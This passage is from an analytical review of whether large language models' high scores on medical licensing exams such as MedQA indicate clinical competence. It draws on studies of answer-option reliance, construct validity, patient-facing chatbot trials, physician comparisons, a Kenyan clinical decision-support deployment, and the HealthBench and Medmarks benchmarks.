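Nananukul and Kejriwal did not remove such questions, and their grader compared each response with a single official answer. They recommend that future tests accept alternative answers, which partly acknowledges the problem. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 49, but the main task was to judge whether an answer matched the key, so the veterinarian could agree with a verdict that marked a sound alternative answer wrong.

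Another difficulty is that several models seem to have reasoned far less when they had no answer options, judging by the paper's cost figures. The table shows accuracy on MedQA next to the average number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per question. The token figures are the study's totals divided by the number of questions. They are only a rough guide because they include the prompt and cover all the benchmarks in each test, not just MedQA.

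| Model | MedQA with options | MedQA without options | Tokens per question with options | Tokens per question without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% | 1,620 | 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 70.2% | 2,620 | 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 69.1% | 1,890 | 990 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% | 1,620 | 180 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 55.2% | 5,730 | 530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% | 1,690 | 390 |

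MedGemma 27B is a medical model from Google. The average question is 82 words long, so a total of 180 tokens leaves room for little more than the question, the instructions and a short answer. MedGemma 27B, the smaller MedGemma 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B lost the most accuracy, and all three used about 90% fewer tokens. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models more dependent on the answer options. It seems at least as likely that these models answered without reasoning through the case.

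Less reasoning can't fully explain the drop, though. Qwen 3.7 Plus still used three quarters as many tokens, yet its MedQA score fell by 24.5 points. The options plainly help, but the study can't show how much of that help is a shortcut and how much is information the question needs.

It also has no human comparison. Doctors would presumably do worse without answer options too, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. The fall in scores is a reason to doubt that multiple-choice scores measure what anyone can produce unaided, but it doesn't show that models rely on the options more than people do.

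Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* provides more evidence of test-taking habits. Changing the order of the options, which has no medical meaning, affected the scores, particularly those of smaller models. More reasoning improved results on most of the tests, but not on Med-HALT-NOTA, where the right answer is missing from the options and the model should choose "none of the above".

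GPT-5.6 Luna gave the official answer to 76.5% of the questions when it had no options to eliminate, and the grader may have rejected some good answers. That takes a great deal of medical knowledge, unless the model had memorised the answers in a form that none of the tests detected, so exam technique alone is unlikely to explain its high scores. But its 94.7% with options can't be read as the share of cases in which it would come up with the right answer by itself, and the gap between the two scores is much larger for the smaller models.

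## Whether passing the exam shows clinical competence

Even if the models have the knowledge the exam tests, and neither contamination nor the answer options explain much of their scores, a pass could still mean less for a model than for a medical student. Clinical competence is the ability to care for patients safely, which includes gathering information, judging, communicating and acting. Multiple-choice questions mostly test judgement, using information that somebody else has already gathered.

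### What a doctor needs besides a pass

To license a doctor, US state medical boards normally require a medical degree, passing scores on all three Steps (or on the parallel osteopathic exam) and at least a year of supervised hospital training after the degree. Some states require more, especially from graduates of foreign schools. Medical schools also have students work on the wards, where senior doctors watch them with patients.

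The USMLE once had a practical part, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which candidates questioned and examined actors playing patients. The organisers suspended it in 2020 because of the pandemic and discontinued it in January 2021. Since then, the boards have relied on schools and teaching hospitals to judge how candidates behave with patients.

Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer (2025), in *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark*, argue that researchers should stop treating licensing exams as a measure of whether a model is ready for medical work. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, make a closely related case. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. The critics' reasoning goes roughly like this:

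1. The exam samples only a small part of what doctors do.
2. For people this is good enough, because a licensed doctor has also been through school and supervised practice, and because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can reason through a case on paper can usually also ask a patient a sensible follow-up question.
3. A language model learned mainly from text. Nobody supervised it on a ward, and it may be excellent at exam questions while failing at things that any passing student can do.
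4. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person.

There is some evidence that people's scores do carry this wider meaning. Norcini and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 197,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania and found that a doctor's USMLE score being one standard deviation higher went with about 5.5% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital. But all of those doctors had completed their training, so the result can't show what a score means without it. Alaa and colleagues compare the exams to the SAT, which is only a proxy for how a student will do at college, and see no reason to assume that the exams work as a proxy for models.

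In an interview for Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji calls the practical danger a "benchmark bias issue". Hospitals may choose a system because it did well on tests that don't resemble clinical work, and then discover its failures when they use it.

These points limit what an exam score can prove, but they don't show that the models are bad at medicine. A model could still do well on a more direct test of clinical competence. Several experiments now address whether models' abilities tend to occur together, as people's do.

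### The American Medical Association's position

In March 2026, a resolution from within the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from "enabling independent licensure" for AI "providers" (AMA, 2026). At its annual meeting in June, the AMA adopted policies that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. In November, it announced a further policy in an article titled "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

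The American Medical Association (AMA) leaves some room for AI agents to gain clinical authority through evidence. Its framework for these agents sets out four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*.

The AMA doesn't issue licences, and its members have an interest in keeping AI out of their profession. But its conclusion fits how licensing works, since passing an exam has never been enough to let a person practise either. States can also let AI do medical work without calling it a doctor. Utah, for example, is piloting autonomous prescribing. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* mentions an op-ed in which the AMA's chief executive addressed the pilot.

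### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

If an exam measured the same ability in people and models, the questions that many people get wrong should also be ones that many models get wrong. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) checked this on Spain's January 2026 exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 with three different amounts of reasoning and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two styles of prompt. The best of these twelve configurations answered 795 of 839 questions (94.8%) correctly across the four professions.

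For each question, the researchers then compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of configurations that did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that people and models ranked the questions identically by difficulty and 0 would mean no relation.

The correlation of 0.40 looks lower than it should because the models did so well. All twelve configurations answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so their results cannot rank those 668 by difficulty. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón simulated models that found the same questions hard as people do but were uniformly better at them, and got a correlation of 0.63. The observed 0.40 should therefore be compared with 0.63, and the gap suggests that models and people differ somewhat in what they find hard.

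The strength of this evidence depends on the simulation, which assumes a single scale of difficulty, and the models came from only two companies. Still, the result affects what an examiner can infer from a score. A person who answers the hard questions correctly can be trusted to answer most of the easy ones, but a model's rare mistakes are less predictable and may include questions that nearly every candidate gets right.

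The models' odds of answering correctly were about a third as high on questions with an image as on other questions, even when the models received the image. Crude exam technique explains little of the 94.8% score, since a program that used only surface features of the questions scored 34.4%, about the same as always choosing the longest option.

García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón warn against treating a model's score as equivalent to a person's. They also say that their results don't establish how models perform clinically or invalidate the exams for human candidates.

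### Similar exam scores, very different answers

Google's first study shows this more directly. Flan-PaLM and its tuned version, Med-PaLM, had almost the same score on MedQA, both above 60%. Singhal and colleagues also had both models answer 140 health questions of the kind the public asks. A panel of clinicians answered the same questions, and nine other clinicians rated all three sets of answers without knowing their source.

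| Clinicians' rating of the answer | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

A model that had passed the exam gave potentially harmful answers about five times as often as clinicians did. Tuning removed nearly all of that difference without changing the exam score, so no one could have used the score to tell whether the original or the tuned model was safer to consult.

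A more favourable reading is that the exam did measure medical knowledge, and that the rest took little training to add. The 40 example answers used in the tuning were far too few to teach a model medicine, so Flan-PaLM presumably had most of the knowledge already and had not learned what a patient needs to hear. But the tuning did not make the answers more accurate. Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong or inappropriate content 13 times as often as the clinicians' did, perhaps because longer answers give more room for mistakes.

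Only one clinician rated each answer, and ratings of harm are subjective. With 140 questions, Med-PaLM's 5.9% and the clinicians' 5.7% each amount to about eight answers, which is too few to show that Med-PaLM was as safe as the clinicians. The difference between 29.7% and 5.9% is much too large to be due to chance.

Med-PaLM 2 did better. In a larger comparison on 1,066 consumer questions, physicians preferred its answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria, including the risk of harm. The exception was again inaccurate or irrelevant content. Its answers were also longer, with a median of 794 characters against 337.5 for physicians on the smaller set of 140 questions. Length may have helped it on criteria such as completeness, and physicians who wrote short answers may not have included everything they knew.

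Singhal and colleagues then tested Med-PaLM 2 on questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. Specialists preferred the model's answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, while generalists rated the two about equally. Both groups preferred specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. These are good results for a model from 2023. But the specialists who sent the questions had already worked out what to ask, so the test didn't measure whether the model could do that.

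### What happened when the public used chatbots

Patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a chatbot's usefulness. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

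The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. People in the fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

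In the transcripts, users left out details that a doctor would have asked about. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but often among several others, and users did not reliably pick it out. In one case, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words and got opposite advice.

This is the best evidence for the critics, because the models could name the conditions but that knowledge still didn't reach the people who needed it. The evidence is weaker on the choice of care, where the models got nearly half the cases wrong even without a user involved. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario, who may have tried less hard than someone with real symptoms. No group consulted a doctor by text, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss a good doctor would have prevented.

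All three models date from the first half of 2024. Newer models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing details, so these percentages can't be applied to the chatbots of late 2026 without repeating the experiment. Later work on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, also suggests caution. Kucharski quotes researchers who re-examined how often a consumer chatbot underestimates urgency and found the rate "highly contingent on evaluation format". An artificial test can make a chatbot look worse or better than it is in use.

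### Models against physicians on realistic cases

People who think the scores indicate clinical ability can point to a growing number of comparisons in which models beat doctors at tasks much closer to clinical practice than MedQA.

Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials with GPT-4. In the first, 50 physicians worked through six diagnostic cases based on real patients. Physicians without GPT-4 scored 74% and those with it 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the second, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. They scored 35.7% without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, against 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. In the diagnostic trial, as in the Oxford study, the model did well by itself, but most of its advantage vanished when a person used it. Here the users were doctors, so a lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

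OpenAI's o1-preview increased AI's lead over physicians in a study from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which *Science* published in April 2026. Reason magazine reported that the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of difficult published cases, compared with about 30% for physicians. On five cases about next steps, the model averaged 89% and physicians averaged 34%.

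Those margins probably overstate the model's advantage. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the study, allenlimd points out that five of the six experiments took their physician scores from earlier publications instead of testing doctors alongside the model. The scoring rules also reward long lists of possibilities, which a model can easily produce.

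The remaining experiment used real emergency department cases and is harder to dismiss. At triage, when little is known about the patient, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases. Two experienced physicians did so in 55.3% and 50.0%. The doctors who graded the answers did not know which were the model's. The model's advantage shrank as more information became available. allenlimd adds that no decision in an emergency department depends only on the list of diagnoses made at triage, because doctors also order tests and watch how the patient responds.

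In all of these experiments, the model read a case that clinicians had written up. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had Google's system AMIE gather the information itself. Actors playing patients consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors preferred it on 25 of their 26 criteria.

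That answers part of the critics' argument, since taking a history is one of the abilities an exam leaves out. It conflicts with the Oxford result less than it seems to, because trained actors know their case and answer questions about it consistently, while the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what was worth typing. The physicians were also working in an unfamiliar medium, since few of them normally consult with patients by text.

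### AI Consult in Kenya

The evidence closest to ordinary care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool Penda had built into its electronic records. As a clinician enters notes, the tool checks them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible serious error that the clinician should look at before going on, though the clinician still makes every decision.

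The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a random sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

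OpenAI took part in the study, and the reviewers judged written records, which may improve when software prompts clinicians to fill them in. Even so, a drop in errors over tens of thousands of real visits is stronger evidence of medical value than an exam score.

AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford study. GPT-4o gave members of the British public no measurable benefit in that study, but it apparently helped Kenyan clinicians make fewer mistakes. The obvious difference is that in Nairobi a trained person questioned and examined the patient, wrote down what mattered and could judge the advice. These results support using a model with good medical knowledge to check clinicians' work, but not licensing one to work alone, because the clinicians supplied the abilities that the critics say an exam doesn't test in a model.

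### HealthBench and Medmarks

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so developers still want tests that they can run on every new model. The best known replacement for exam questions is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, mostly between a chatbot and a patient. For each one, physicians wrote a list of things that a good reply should or should not contain, such as advice to call an ambulance, and gave each item positive or negative points. A model writes the next reply in the conversation, another model checks it against the list, and

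score = points earned / maximum possible points

When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on it and GPT-4o scored 32%. HealthBench has no pass mark, and o3's 60% is unrelated to the exam's. GPT-4o scored well above 60% on exam questions, so HealthBench clearly tests something that those questions do not.

HealthBench addresses one part of the objection, because the model has to write a useful reply instead of choosing from options. The problem in the Oxford study remains, because the earlier turns of each conversation are fixed and the test ends with the model's reply, so no score depends on whether a patient understood or followed the advice.

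Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on *Medmarks*, a broader suite that combines 30 public benchmarks. It includes tests of medical calculation and of correcting errors in clinical notes, as well as HealthBench itself. It also still includes MedQA, one of 19 benchmarks in the suite whose answers a program can check. Other language models judge the answers to the open-ended benchmarks.

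Some models rank quite differently on the two kinds of test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks but eighth of the twelve models listed for the open-ended ones. Its high score on questions with a fixed answer was evidently a poor guide to how well the judges thought it wrote. However, one of the main judges was GPT-5 mini, and the top two models in the open-ended ranking were also from OpenAI.

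Medmarks ranks models by how often they beat one another. This helps a hospital choose between two models, but the better one may still not be good enough to use. The suite includes two simulated clinical environments, AgentClinic and MedR-Bench, in which a model must work with incomplete information over several turns. These come closest to what the critics ask for. But when Bean and colleagues also tried using simulated patients in place of their human participants, the simulations did not predict where real people would fail.
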